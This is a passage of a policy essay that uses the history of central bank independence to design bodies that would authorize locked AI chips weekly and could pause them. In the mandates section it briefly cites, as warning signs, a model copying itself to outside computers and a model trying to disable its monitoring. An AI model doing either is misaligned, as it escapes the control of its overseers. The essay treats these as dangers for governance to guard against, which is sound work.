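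Burns assured Nixon that he was looking after the money supply, but his diary doesn't prove that he gave in. The votes on the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee are more suggestive. Between Burns's appointment and the 1972 election, members cast 22 dissenting votes, 20 of them for tighter policy. From the election until Nixon resigned, they cast 17, 12 of them for easier policy. The economist Robert Hetzel explains Burns's conduct more charitably, saying that he blamed inflation on things like union power rather than on monetary policy. Burns could have believed this and still been glad to please Nixon.

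Drechsel estimated the effect with a statistical model of quarterly contacts, interest rates, prices, output and government finances. He defined a political pressure shock as an event that raises contacts, lowers interest rates and raises prices, and required such shocks to explain most of the jump in contacts in late 1971. Ten extra contacts in a quarter lowered the short-term interest rate by about 1 percentage point and left prices about 4 percent higher after several years, with no clear gain in output. An ordinary interest rate cut of the same size raised output by about 2 percent after two years, and its effect on prices soon faded. Half of Nixon's pressure for six months would be 17 contacts, which would raise prices by roughly 7 percent (1.7 × 4).

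These numbers are rough. The model assumes that prices rise in the first two quarters, so only the later increase is a finding. At many horizons, the range of plausible estimates includes zero. Without the assumption about 1971, the lasting effect on prices disappears. The effect is also weaker if Drechsel leaves out the years before 1951, when the Federal Reserve had less formal freedom from the Treasury. But he got similar results when he added Lyndon Johnson's pressure in the 1960s as a second episode.

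Nixon's 34 contacts in six months average more than one a week, which is how often signers would have to decide. Federal Reserve chair Arthur Burns was never dismissed or overruled, and his colleagues' open dissents didn't stop him from giving in. A key holder whose chief signer is a friend of the host country's president could give in to pressure the same way.

The practice continues. The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026) reports that President Trump and Kevin Warsh, whom he chose as chair, have spoken several times since Warsh took over in May. The Federal Reserve publishes a calendar of its chair's scheduled meetings, but the calendar doesn't include the earlier calls, which became public because Trump mentioned them.

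### Tweets and interest rates

Public attacks are easier to measure, because investors react to them within minutes. Bianchi, Kind and Kung (2019), in *Threats to Central Bank Independence*, studied Trump's tweets from June 2015 to January 2021 in which he pushed for lower rates. They used federal funds futures, contracts whose price depends on the average level of the Federal Reserve's main interest rate in a future month. When the price changes, traders' expectations for that rate have changed.

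The researchers compared the last price before each tweet with the first price at least five minutes after it. On average, the expected rate fell by 0.26 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The Federal Reserve usually moves its rate by 25 basis points at a time, so this fall means traders thought a cut was about 1 percentage point more likely. Contracts that expired before the next rate-setting meeting didn't move, which suggests that the tweets hadn't simply disturbed the market.

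| | Average fall per tweet | All tweets together, next 1 to 4 meetings | All tweets together, 9 or more meetings ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes after the tweet | 0.26 basis points | 10 | 27 |
| One day after the tweet | 2.15 basis points | 64 | 115 |

The true effect probably lies between the two rows. Traders may need more than five minutes to digest a tweet, but other news also arrives over a full day. For comparison, the Federal Reserve raised rates by 225 basis points between December 2015 and December 2018. Bianchi and his co-authors also estimated that actual rates fell in the months after the tweets, while output and prices tended to rise. If the tweets had merely revealed that the economy was weak, output should have fallen.

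A president could influence the Federal Reserve's decisions by changing what traders expect, even if nobody at the Fed cared what the president wrote. Its officials watch market expectations closely and may hesitate to disappoint them.

*Jawboning the Fed* (Baretti, Collodel and Zacché, 2026) covers a much longer period, from 1988 to 2025. Three language models, voting by majority, searched about 11,700 Reuters articles for events in which a US politician publicly pressed for lower or higher rates. A call for lower rates reduced the expected rate by about 1 basis point, with no effect at horizons beyond three months. Calls for higher rates had no detectable effect. The response was larger outside Trump's presidencies, so it isn't peculiar to him. It was also larger when the Federal Reserve's board was aligned with the administration, which suggests that traders consider how likely officials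 are to listen.

### The investigation of Jerome Powell

In January 2026 Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, announced that the Justice Department had served the Fed with grand jury subpoenas and threatened to indict him over his Senate testimony about the renovation of the Fed's headquarters. Powell said the real reason was that the Fed had set interest rates by its own assessment of the public interest rather than following the president's preferences.

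Associated Press' *Justice Department Drops Criminal Probe of Fed Chair Powell* (2026) reports that a prosecutor conceded at a closed hearing in March that the government had not yet found evidence of a crime. Judge James Boasberg then quashed the subpoenas, saying prosecutors had produced "essentially zero evidence". Prosecutors later went to the construction site unannounced, and the people there sent them away.

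Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, had meanwhile refused to let Trump's nominees to the Federal Reserve go forward while the investigation was open, which held up Warsh, Trump's choice to succeed Powell. On April 24 Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, closed the investigation and left the Federal Reserve's inspector general to examine the building costs, though she said she would not hesitate to restart the investigation. In October a spokesperson said the Justice Department was not reopening it, according to Reuters' *DOJ will not reopen criminal probe into Fed’s Powell, spokesperson says* (2026).

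The judge's ruling mattered, but it also mattered that Trump happened to need the Senate to confirm a new chair that spring, and that one senator who wasn't running for reelection could delay the confirmation. A president who needed nothing from the Senate might have kept the investigation open for years. Even this investigation lasted about fifteen weeks, so a signer in Powell's position would have made about fifteen weekly decisions under threat of indictment. A key holder should at least set aside money for its signers' lawyers.

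### Choosing the successor

A government can wait for a governor's term to end and appoint someone more agreeable. Bolhuis and colleagues found that inflation tends to be higher under governors chosen for political reasons. But a new chair doesn't always do what the government wants. Under Warsh, the Federal Reserve raised rates in September 2026 for the first time since 2023, and Trump complained that Warsh should have voted against the increase.

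Hindustan Times' *The Democratic surge will cap Trump's reach at the Fed* explains why a single appointment has limited effect. Twelve people vote on interest rates at each meeting. Seven are governors whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, but the other five run regional Federal Reserve banks and are not political appointees. By November 2026 Trump had appointed three of the twelve. Stephen Miran, a White House adviser whom he put on the board in 2025, voted for easier policy at all six meetings he attended, alone at five of them. Powell stayed on as a governor after his term as chair ended, which kept Trump from filling his seat. That seat runs until January 2028.

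This is another reason to have several states appoint a key holder's signers, because a new chief signer would still have to persuade colleagues who owed the host government nothing.

### Who pushes back?

The American evidence doesn't fit very well with the theory that investors punish a government for bullying its central bank. In that theory, investors who expect more inflation demand a higher interest rate on long-term government bonds, so the government's borrowing costs rise the same day. Bianchi and his co-authors found that after Trump's tweets about the Federal Reserve, yields on government bonds fell at every maturity up to thirty years and share prices rose. Baretti and colleagues found that the dollar fell after calls for lower rates but expected inflation didn't change.

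The attacks since 2025 have done more financial damage. Ivan Frankovic and Sören Karau, economists at Germany's central bank, found that bond yields still fell when pressure rose, but so did share prices and the dollar, while gold became more expensive. The bank's president, Joachim Nagel, in his speech *Central bank independence – why it matters* (2026), took this to mean that investors were worried about American institutions and that such attacks backfire. Saying they backfire seems a little too strong, because an American president who wants cheaper government borrowing gets it, at least for a while, and may accept a fall in share prices in exchange.

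Voters dislike inflation, but their anger usually comes late. Nixon's approval rating rose to 62 percent around the 1972 election, and most of the inflation came afterward. Prices were already high when Americans voted in November 2026, and the Republicans lost control of Congress, partly because of the cost of living, according to The Straits Times. The Democrats will be able to block Trump's nominees to the Federal Reserve, so anger over prices has helped to protect the Fed from a president who wanted lower rates.

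Other central banks can offer moral support. Within days of Powell's announcement, the heads of the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and several others published a joint statement of solidarity with him. It had no legal force, and nobody can say how much it helped. New Zealand's foreign minister publicly rebuked the governor of his country's central bank, who had signed the statement, for getting involved in American politics.

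### Posen's argument

Adam Posen argued in 1995 that support of this kind, rather than the law, keeps inflation low. A bank that has lent money at a fixed interest rate loses when inflation rises, because borrowers repay in money that buys less. Banks and other financial firms therefore have reason to lobby against inflation. Where they are politically strong, Posen argued, a country gets low inflation and is also likely to pass a law making its central bank independent. The law then appears to have lowered inflation, although the lobby brought about both the law and the low inflation. If he is right, copying the law to a country without such a lobby should do very little to lower inflation.

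Nagel's speech lists several replies. Itai Agur found that in advanced economies, reforms making central banks independent came before falls in inflation, and that falls in inflation didn't predict reforms. Christopher Crowe and Ellen Meade could not reproduce the early correlations in newer data, but when they used instrumental variables, they found that independence lowered inflation. This method uses only the differences in independence that an outside factor can explain, to remove the influence of inflation itself. Harold Brumm concluded that independence and inflation affect each other, but that the link between more independence and lower inflation survives. According to Nagel, the effect is often smaller in more careful studies but doesn't disappear.

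The timing evidence counts against the idea that low inflation causes reform, but it is weaker against Posen, because a lobby that grew stronger could bring about the reform first and the low inflation later. Crowe and Meade's approach is more relevant, provided that their outside factors don't also affect inflation through the strength of the lobby. Other studies that Nagel cites are less encouraging. One covered more than 100 countries and found that independence had a significant effect in only a minority of them. Of two more recent studies, one found an effect only in developing economies and the other only in advanced economies.

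Posen's account is also incomplete, because financial firms don't always want tight money. Share prices rose after Trump's tweets, which gave many investors reason to be pleased. The law seems to give central banks some protection, but they also need supporters. Even Nagel, who heads an independent central bank, lists broad support from politicians, financial markets and the public among the conditions for independence to succeed.

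### Who would pay a key holder?

The Federal Reserve pays its costs from its own income, so it needs no annual budget vote, and it gives the Treasury what is left. It can also operate at a loss. In 2023 it paid banks more interest than it earned and lost about $114 billion, but it recorded the loss as an amount to recover from future profits and did not ask Congress for help.

Some central banks are less well protected. After heavy losses, Sweden's Riksbank had to ask parliament for 43.7 billion kronor in 2024 and got 25 billion. Nobody meant this as punishment, but a hostile parliament could use the same rule to attach conditions to the money.

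Freedom from budget votes can also expose an institution to pressure. The Federal Reserve could decide for itself what to spend on its headquarters, and the cost gave prosecutors an opportunity to investigate Powell. A key holder should probably have modest offices and an outside auditor.

Nobody has designed a budget for a key holder, so these figures are invented. Suppose each of the three bodies costs $40 million a year and annual sales of locked chips come to $300 billion. A levy of 0.04 percent on those sales would raise the $120 million they need. But few people would buy chips during a soft pause, so most of the income would disappear when the key holders needed it most. A levy that grows with sales would also give them a reason to want the industry to grow. Central banks avoid a similar temptation by giving up their surplus, and a key holder could likewise have a fixed budget and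 return anything above it.

An endowment would solve both problems but cost more. Each key holder would need about $1.3 billion, earning 3 percent a year after inflation, to spend $40 million a year forever. A cheaper compromise is to pay for ordinary years with the levy and have each key holder build up a reserve of $120 million, or three years' costs, before the lock comes into use. The reserve would cover a pause of one to two years and leave some money for lawsuits. Each key holder should keep its reserve in more than one country, because a host government could freeze a local account.

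The legal wording also needs care. Congress set up a US consumer protection agency to draw its money from the Federal Reserve's earnings. In November 2025 the Justice Department argued that the agency could no longer do so because the Federal Reserve was making losses. A judge rejected the argument the following month, but a key holder might not be able to wait that long. The treaty could avoid such disputes by stating amounts of money, adjusted for inflation, and requiring payment before a new chip receives its first authorization.

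### Who would defend a key holder?

If Posen is even partly right, a key holder's main weakness is political. Banks that feared inflation had a business reason to support a strict central bank, and the money and staff to lobby for one. The AI industry and its investors also have money and staff for lobbying, but a pause would cost them a great deal. Suppose they have spent $1 trillion on locked chips that stay useful for five years. A year's pause would waste about $200 billion, before counting lost sales. The levy above would take more than 1,600 years to raise enough to compensate them.

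Financial markets would probably make this worse. Traders react to a president's tweet within minutes, and would surely react at least as quickly to a rumor that a key holder might refuse to sign. Shares in AI companies would fall, along with the value of the pension funds that hold them, and every government would see the losses the same day. The benefit of a pause, a lower chance of some catastrophe, has no market price. A successful pause would also leave little evidence that it had worked, whereas a country that weakens its central bank usually sees the harm within a few years.

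Some groups might still take the key holder's side. Insurers would pay for accidents caused by AI and know how to price risk, but they would have no financial reason to prevent a disaster that left no one to collect. Workers who expect AI to replace them might welcome a pause for reasons unrelated to safety, which could make their support awkward as well as useful. The most promising allies are probably states without large AI companies. They would lose less from a pause than the leading AI powers, they would share the danger, and a treaty could give them the right to appoint signers. Many of them depend on the United States or China for trade or defense, so they might prefer to show their support quietly.

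The other key holders could support one that is under pressure, as foreign central banks supported Powell, and the signing threshold affects how likely they are to do so. If all three must sign, the other two might urge a key holder that refused alone to sign. If only two of the three must sign, a pause would need two refusals, so no key holder would have to defend the pause alone.

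## Could a key holder's mandate be as narrow as price stability?

A key holder could have a narrow mandate, but its work would be harder to check than a central bank's. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month or quarter. No agency publishes a comparable measure of the danger from AI, so a key holder who stopped the chips would have to point to evidence that others could dispute. Central banks have the same problem when they try to prevent financial crises, and their independence is less secure in that job than in setting interest rates.

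### Who chooses the goal?

Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* (1994), distinguished goal independence, the freedom to choose the aims, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose the means. A bank with goal independence could decide, for example, that steady output matters more than steady prices. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a fixed rate has neither kind. Debelle and Fischer thought the Federal Reserve had both, since its vague mandate gave it considerable say over its own goals.

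New Zealand's central bank was their example of instrument independence alone. Inflation there had been around 10 to 15 percent a year since the early 1970s, according to McDermott and Williams. A 1989 law made price stability the only objective of monetary policy and required the finance minister and the governor to agree publicly on what that meant. Their first agreement, published in the New Zealand Gazette's *Education and Finance Notices* (1990), called for inflation of 0 to 2 percent by the year ending December 1992. The governor could then run monetary policy as he thought necessary, but could face criticism or even dismissal for missing the target, according to *Legislating for independence* in Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia.

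New Zealand's politicians have kept control of the goal and changed it. They added an employment objective in 2018, and a new finance minister removed it in December 2023, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Monetary Policy Remit amended* (2023). The inflation target is now 1 to 3 percent. Both changes were public, and neither gave the minister a say in the next interest rate decision. Governments have also judged governors less mechanically than the 1989 law might suggest. The governor kept his job even though inflation went far above the target after the pandemic.

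Debelle and Fischer also tested whether a clear goal helps. In 17 industrial countries, inflation was about 2 percentage points lower where the law required the central bank to pursue stable money, after allowing for whether the bank controlled interest rates and whether it had to finance the government. But the margin of error was almost as large as the estimate, and a more detailed grading of the banks' objectives showed no significant effect. The better argument for a clear goal is that people can hold a bank accountable only for a goal they can identify. Debelle and Fischer worried that without accountability an independent bank would become too strict and ignore the recessions it caused.

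A key holder on the New Zealand model would have less freedom than a central bank because the key holder would have only one instrument. It could judge only whether the evidence met the conditions that states had agreed, and states might try to remove even that discretion by writing conditions that need no judgment. Debelle and Fischer noted that a fixed monetary rule would need only a technical institute to carry it out. But technicians holding a compute key would still need protection, because a government could order them to sign in violation of the rule.

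### Tucker's tests

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, who spent thirty years at the Bank of England, sets out when a democracy should hand decisions to officials whom voters can't remove. He rejects expertise as a sufficient reason, because experts can advise publicly and leave the decision to a politician. He looks for a problem of credible commitment, in which time inconsistency makes governments break sensible promises, and for six other conditions. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the list. Tucker doesn't discuss compute keys, so the answers in this table are inferences.

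| Tucker's condition for delegating | Does the signing decision meet it? |
|---|---|
| The goal can be specified | Only if states agree on a list of dangers |
| Society's preferences are fairly stable and concern a major social cost | The cost could be enormous, but governments disagree about whether to slow AI at all |
| Governments have trouble committing to a settled policy | Yes |
| The tools should work, and outside experts can assess them | Not yet, because nobody has built the lock |
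| The officials won't make big choices about distribution, values or political power | No, unless states make those choices beforehand |
| The legislature can oversee the body | Only in part, because no legislature covers all the states involved |
| Society can reward the officials with esteem | Doubtful, because few people would recognize a successful pause |

The signing decision clearly passes one of the seven tests. Setting interest rates does much better, though not perfectly. One test is whether the public's preferences are settled. Tucker's slides contrast financial stability with environmental policy on this test, presumably because voters still disagree about how much to pay for a cleaner environment. AI policy seems closer to environmental policy in this respect.

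The condition about big choices is the hardest to meet. A pause would take income from some companies and countries and give others time to catch up. Tucker's example of a bad delegation is the US agency that oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Congress told it to extend home ownership, limit risk and protect the financial system. *Unelected Power*, a 2018 review in The American Interest, objects that these goals conflict and that choosing between them makes some people richer and others poorer. Congress had avoided the choice by passing it to an official it couldn't easily remove. A treaty telling signers to "balance safety and progress" would pass on the choice in the same way.

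Tucker would leave a task with politicians if it can't pass the tests. For compute keys, this supports the New Zealand division of labor, with states deciding in advance how much economic loss a given level of danger justifies. A key holder could then meet the conditions on goals and on big choices. It would also come closer to meeting the condition on preferences, since ratification of the treaty would show that at least the ratifying governments had agreed. The arrangement would still depend on the lock working.

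### Interest rates or bank crises?

In *Central Bank Independence – in Need of Further Thinking*, a speech he gave in April as governor of the Bank of England, Bailey (2026) compares the two jobs of a modern central bank. Monetary policy has a numerical target, but financial stability covers many things, and no single number can capture it because it consists of the absence of crises. "Success in the world of financial stability comes when nothing happens," he said. He called the delegation of this job "a less robust contract" and concluded that central banks' independence in doing it is not robust enough.

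Private interests also press harder on bank supervisors than on those who set interest rates. Interest rates affect everyone, but bank safety rules require particular firms to do things they would rather not do, and those firms lobby directly. Bailey says this lobbying grows as the last crisis recedes, which is when supervisors should be building up defenses. When he once quoted the economist Hyman Minsky's warning that people forget crises, a listener asked whether it was time to stop citing Minsky.

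In *Central Bank Independence: Mandates, Balance Sheets and Governance*, a talk at the Hoover Institution in May, Wilkins (2026) drew a similar contrast. Carolyn Wilkins sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the financial system. Rate-setters get frequent feedback from inflation data and can explain a missed target while the miss is happening. Financial stability has a "long fuse", because weaknesses may not cause losses for years. Supervisors are therefore tempted to leave a weak bank alone and hope it recovers, a practice called forbearance.

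Financial stability seems the closer model for a key holder's task. Like bank supervisors, signers would be trying to prevent a rare event on evidence that companies would contest, and they could easily put off acting by signing for one more week. Their task might be harder than a bank supervisor's, since there have been many bank failures to learn from and nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. Their tool, however, is more like an interest rate. Bank supervisors have many tools that affect individual firms, while one signature that unlocks every machine can't favor a single company. This should reduce lobbying for special treatment, although AI companies could still lobby together against any pause.

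If this is right, a key holder would get less protection from its mandate than a rate-setter. Bailey's remedy is to define both of a central bank's jobs as protecting the value of money. Stable prices preserve what a pound buys, and a sound banking system keeps a pound in one account worth the same as a pound in another. A key holder has no comparable idea that could define its job, because few people already regard "safe AI" as one definite thing.

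Tucker's approach to financial stability is more useful here. He found no good way to measure whether a central bank managed the credit cycle well, so he would have politicians choose how much stress the system must withstand and the central bank ensure that it can. States could do something similar with AI. Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe, but inspectors can test whether a developer's security stops a skilled team of intruders, or whether its monitoring catches a model that tries to disable it. A mandate could refer to tests like these.

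### Three possible mandates

Nobody has published a mandate for a key holder in detail, so the three drafts below are illustrations:

- **Warning signs:** sign every week unless inspectors have verified an event on the treaty's list.
- **Safety conditions:** sign only if inspectors confirm that developers currently meet the treaty's conditions.
- **General discretion:** sign unless, in the signers' judgment, running the chips would seriously endanger the public.

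| Mandate | Evidence that stops the chips | If the evidence is missing | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | A verified event, such as a model copying itself to outside computers without permission | The chips run | Hide the event, or stay just outside its definition |
| Safety conditions | A failed or missing test | The chips stop | Prepare for the test, or get states to weaken it |
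| General discretion | Whatever persuades the signers | The signers decide | Choose or pressure the signers |

Bank regulation shows how firms game the first two kinds of rule. The international Basel standards of 1988 and 2004 required banks to fund a minimum share of their assets with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. The standards treated loans and securities differently, so banks had a reason to hold mortgages as securities. The 2004 version also let banks calculate some requirements with their own risk models, which, as The American Interest notes, encouraged them to underestimate risks.

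Under the warning-sign mandate, a developer that suspected its model could do something on the list might decide not to test for it, so inspectors would have to run the tests themselves. A government could also delay verification by refusing inspectors entry, and the key holders would keep signing in the meantime. Counting a refusal as a warning sign would let any state stop the world's chips by refusing entry. A separate penalty for refusing, such as a ban on buying new chips, looks safer.

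A list will also miss dangers that nobody foresaw. Tucker's principles address this by requiring a procedure, written in advance, for disasters that take an agency to the limits of its powers. Elected politicians may extend those powers, but only formally and in public. The equivalent for a key holder would be an emergency vote by member states to add an event to the list, which would be slower than letting the signers act on their own.

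The safety-condition mandate puts the burden of proof on the developers, so nobody gains by hiding evidence or delaying an inspection. But it works badly with a universal signature, because one careless developer would stop everyone's chips. Suppose 20 developers each independently pass their tests in 99 percent of weeks. All 20 would pass in only about 82 percent of weeks, so the chips would stop in nine or ten weeks of a typical year. A company that had fallen behind might fail on purpose. States would probably respond by weakening the tests until nobody failed them.

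Of the three, only general discretion covers every surprise, but it also comes closest to the goal independence that Debelle and Fischer argued against. It would make decisions depend heavily on who is appointed. Tucker wants a specific objective partly because it limits what politicians can gain by choosing the officials. A signer with general discretion couldn't tell an angry minister that the treaty left no choice.

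The warning-sign mandate seems the best of the three, despite its gaps, because signers would establish facts and leave the trade-offs to states. It also needs a rule for ending a pause. Wilkins wants central banks to set exit strategies for their emergency tools, and a treaty could do the same for pauses. Signers might resume signing when inspectors confirmed that developers had fixed the specific problem, or on a fixed date unless member states voted to continue the pause. The first option uses safety conditions, but only for the developers involved in the original event.

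### A switch instead of a dial

Central banks usually change interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point and can reverse the change at a later meeting. A committee that disagrees about the economy can compromise on a smaller move. Signers can't compromise this way, because they can only give or withhold a signature.

This makes small differences of opinion matter a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year's pause costs $200 billion and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $20 trillion. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance is above 2 percent, because half of 2 percent of $20 trillion is $200 billion. A signer who puts the chance at 1.9 percent should sign and one who puts it at 2.1 percent should refuse, although no one could measure so small a difference. Two rate-setters who disagreed that slightly would probably vote for the same rate. A list of warning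 signs helps with this too, because signers who use one don't have to estimate the chance.

Rare mistakes also add up when key holders decide every week. If a key holder wrongly refuses to sign in one week out of a thousand, the chance of at least one wrongful stop in ten years is about 41 percent. If there are three key holders who make such mistakes independently, and all three must sign, the chance is about 79 percent. If only two of the three must sign, it is below 0.2 percent. That last figure is too low, because all three would probably rely on the same inspectors and could make the same mistake at once.

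Tucker also thinks, as a matter of principle, that an independent agency should not interfere with people's liberties more than its purpose requires. He criticizes blanket limits on home borrowing because less intrusive options exist. A pause that stopped a hospital's computers because of an event in one laboratory would be a much more extreme case. States therefore have a reason to use inspections, fines and orders against single developers first, and to reserve the list for dangers that those measures can't contain.

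The lock could allow partial cuts in computing power. In designs that meter each chip's usage, a weekly signature could authorize 100, 60 or 10 percent of the normal allowance and still be the same for every machine. Signers could then respond to a moderate warning with a moderate cut. But adjustable limits would also make it easier for signers to give in, because a government could ask for 10 percent more each week without ever demanding an end to the pause. A partial cut might not slow the dangerous work either, since a developer with 60 percent of its usual computing power could spend all of it on training a new model and cut off its customers. If states wanted adjustable limits, they would do better to write a few levels into the treaty, each tied to its own warning signs.

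### How could anyone tell whether a pause was right?

A pause that prevents a catastrophe looks the same afterward as a pause that nobody needed. Suppose the signers correctly estimate that a danger has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year and that a pause would cut it to 1 percent. They pause, and no catastrophe happens that year. The chance that one would have happened without the pause is about 4 percent (0.04 ÷ 0.99). Critics who say that nothing would have gone wrong are right about 24 times out of 25, even if cutting the risk by 4 points clearly justified the pause.

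New Zealand's way of judging a governor by results can't work under those conditions. People would also notice an unnecessary pause much more easily than a signature that should have been withheld, which would attract no attention unless the catastrophe happened. Signers who wanted a good reputation would therefore lean toward signing. Tucker relies on professional esteem to keep independent officials loyal to their task, but the desire for esteem might lead signers to sign when they shouldn't.

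Reviewers could judge the signers' conduct instead. Wilkins recommends that outsiders review a central bank's emergency actions and that the bank publish the lessons. After a pause, reviewers would ask whether the event was on the list, whether the evidence was good enough when the signers acted, and whether they resumed when the treaty required it. Public reaction would be a poor substitute. In his later speech *The institutional form of independent central banks* (2026), Bailey notes that some critics think central banks are too close to the financial industry, while the industry complains of too much regulation, and he concedes that attacks from both sides don't prove a central bank right.

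Researchers could gather some evidence during the pause, because Buterin's version would leave 1 to 10 percent of the world's computing power running, which is probably enough to examine the model that set off the warning. They might find that it could have done serious harm, or that the inspectors had misread a harmless fault. If it was a false alarm, states could correct the list, much as New Zealand's governments have revised their inflation target, and keep the signers who had followed it.

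## How open should key holders be, and who could overrule them?

Key holders should probably publish their decisions and reasons immediately, but the names behind each vote only years later. If anyone can overrule them, it should be a large majority of the treaty's member states, and each override should be public and last only a few weeks. These are inferences from central banks, which have tried several degrees of openness. We have less evidence about overruling, because governments have hardly ever used the laws that let them overrule central banks.

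### How central banks explain themselves

The Bank of Canada announces interest rate decisions on eight fixed dates a year, explains each one at a press conference, and publishes its forecasts four times a year. Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl point out in *Don't Take It for Granted* (2025) that the law requires none of this. It does require an annual report and an audit by two accounting firms. The governor also testifies to parliamentary committees. In Britain, a Treasury official can attend the Bank of England's interest rate meetings and speak, but not vote. This gives the government an open way to make its case.

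Central banks in rich and poor countries alike have become more open. *Trends in Monetary Policy Transparency* (Dincer, Eichengreen and Geraats, 2022) scored 112 of them from 1998 to 2019 on how much they disclosed about their objectives, their data and forecasts, how they reached decisions, the decisions themselves, and how well their policies worked. A summary of this work for SUERF (2023), a European network of economists and central bankers, argues that openness makes accountability possible, which gives independent central banks legitimacy. The scores can't test that argument because they measure disclosure, not what the public thinks of it.

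### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

A better test came by accident. Federal Reserve staff had taped interest rate meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and committee members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and members expected the same for future meetings. The chair, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

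*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used software that sorts words into topics to study the 149 meetings that Greenspan chaired. After 1993 the meetings became more scripted, with less back-and-forth and more talk of numbers. The economy had also changed, so the paper compared newer members with experienced ones. Publicity should affect newcomers more because they have more of a reputation to build.

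It led newcomers to use more numbers and cover more topics in the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare for weeks. The researchers call this discipline. In the policy discussion, which the chair opens with a proposal, they spoke up less often, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language, which suggests conformity. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, once said that a young president with a career to make and "a family to feed" tends to oppose the governors more gently.

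Hansen and colleagues think discipline was at least as strong as conformity, because other members, especially Greenspan, became more likely to take up topics that newcomers had raised. But this measures influence on discussion, and the study doesn't show that interest rate decisions improved.

The two halves of the meeting suggest different rules for key holders. Signers could each write an assessment of the evidence before they meet, to be published later, which should encourage preparation. They could then debate without a transcript, with the chief signer speaking last. The Bank of England similarly publishes transcripts of its decision meetings after eight years but keeps no transcripts of the earlier discussions. Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, recommended this arrangement to the Bank in 2014.

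### Should votes carry names?

When the Bank of England announces an interest rate decision, it also publishes how each committee member voted. Any member who votes oddly has to explain it to Parliament and the press. The ECB has published accounts of its meetings since 2015, but they don't say who argued or voted for what. One reason is that the national governors on its council are supposed to decide for the whole euro area. If Italy's governor voted for higher rates during an Italian recession, publishing that vote would make it easy for Italian politicians to attack the governor.

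Key holders look more like the ECB in this respect, at least if several states appoint the signers. Publishing how each signer voted would also help anyone trying to bribe or threaten a signer, because they could check whether the signer had complied. Elections use secret ballots partly for this reason.

Secrecy about votes has to be fairly strict to work. Suppose a body of five refuses to sign by three votes to two, and the host government knows that two of the signers are its friends. If the key holder publishes the count, the government can work out who the other three are. Publishing a unanimous count would reveal how everyone voted. A key holder would therefore have to publish only the result. In June 2024 the ECB's president told reporters that all but one governor had supported a rate cut, and Austria's governor, Robert Holzmann, disclosed that he was the exception. He was free to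 do so, but key signers would need to be unable to prove how they voted, because otherwise they could be forced to.

Secrecy hides corrupt signers as well as honest ones. An outside court could have confidential access to the votes, and the key holder could publish the names after, say, five years, when any pause the signers had ordered would be over. The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that even a five-year delay leaves some pressure to conform. That pressure seems acceptable if it comes mainly from signers' wish to look competent, and if nobody can threaten a signer over a current vote.

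Some of the evidence would also need to stay secret for a while. If signers stopped the chips because a model had found a way into other companies' computers, publishing the details could help someone repeat the attack. Signers could name the listed event immediately and release the evidence once developers had fixed the weakness.

### How governments overrule central banks

Canada's override clause came out of a dispute between the government and James Coyne, governor of the Bank of Canada. Coyne had criticized the government in speeches, and ministers thought his monetary policy was too tight. In 1961 the government introduced a bill declaring his post vacant. The House of Commons passed it, the Senate rejected it, and Coyne resigned anyway. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on condition that the government clarify who was ultimately responsible for monetary policy. Since 1967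 the finance minister has been able to overrule the bank's decision without removing the governor.

The *Bank of Canada Act* (1985) requires the directive to be in writing, in specific terms and for a stated period. Britain's equivalent for interest rates is in *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998) of the Bank of England Act, and New Zealand's was in the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Monetary Policy) Amendment Act 2018*. A newer law has replaced the New Zealand act and also provides for such orders.

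| | Britain | Canada | New Zealand (2018 law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can overrule | The Treasury, after consulting the governor | The finance minister, with cabinet approval, after consulting the governor | The cabinet, on the finance minister's advice |
| When | If the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it | If the minister and the bank disagree about monetary policy | No emergency needed |
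| What changes | The policy decision | The policy decision | The objective |
| Publicity | An order laid before Parliament, which lapses after 28 sitting days unless both houses approve it | Immediate publication, and notice to Parliament within 15 days | A public order |
| Longest duration | 3 months | The period stated in the directive | 12 months |
| Known uses | None by 2020 | None by late 2025 | None |

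New Zealand's government used a gentler form of influence when it issued a public order (2021) replacing the monetary policy committee's remit. The new remit drew attention to the government's policy of making house prices more sustainable. The committee still set interest rates, and anyone could read what the government had asked for.

Britain also has an older and much broader power under a 1946 law, which lets the Treasury give the Bank of England any direction it thinks necessary in the public interest and doesn't require the Treasury to tell anyone. In 1998 Parliament excluded monetary policy from this power. Salib and Skinner (2020), in *Executive Override of Central Banks*, found no sign that any government has used it. Alistair Darling, the finance minister during the 2007–08 financial crisis, considered using it to change the Bank's emergency lending. He decided that a public row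 with the governor would be disastrous, and in practice he could hardly have kept the order secret.

A broad power also attracts requests to use it. In 1953 a member of Parliament wanted the Treasury to order the Bank to replace its banknotes faster, so that the Queen's portrait would be on them in time for her coronation. Salib and Skinner note that members have made far fewer requests to use the narrower powers. A minister who can act only in an extreme emergency has a good excuse for refusing.

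Salib and Skinner suggest that a narrow, public override may protect a central bank better than no override, because an American president who can't give orders openly may apply pressure in private. Canada's experience gives this only limited support. In 2023 the premiers of three provinces asked the Bank of Canada to stop raising rates, and the finance minister called a decision to hold them "a welcome relief". Canada's override clause gave ministers a formal way to disagree, but commenting was easier.

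### Can an unused override still work?

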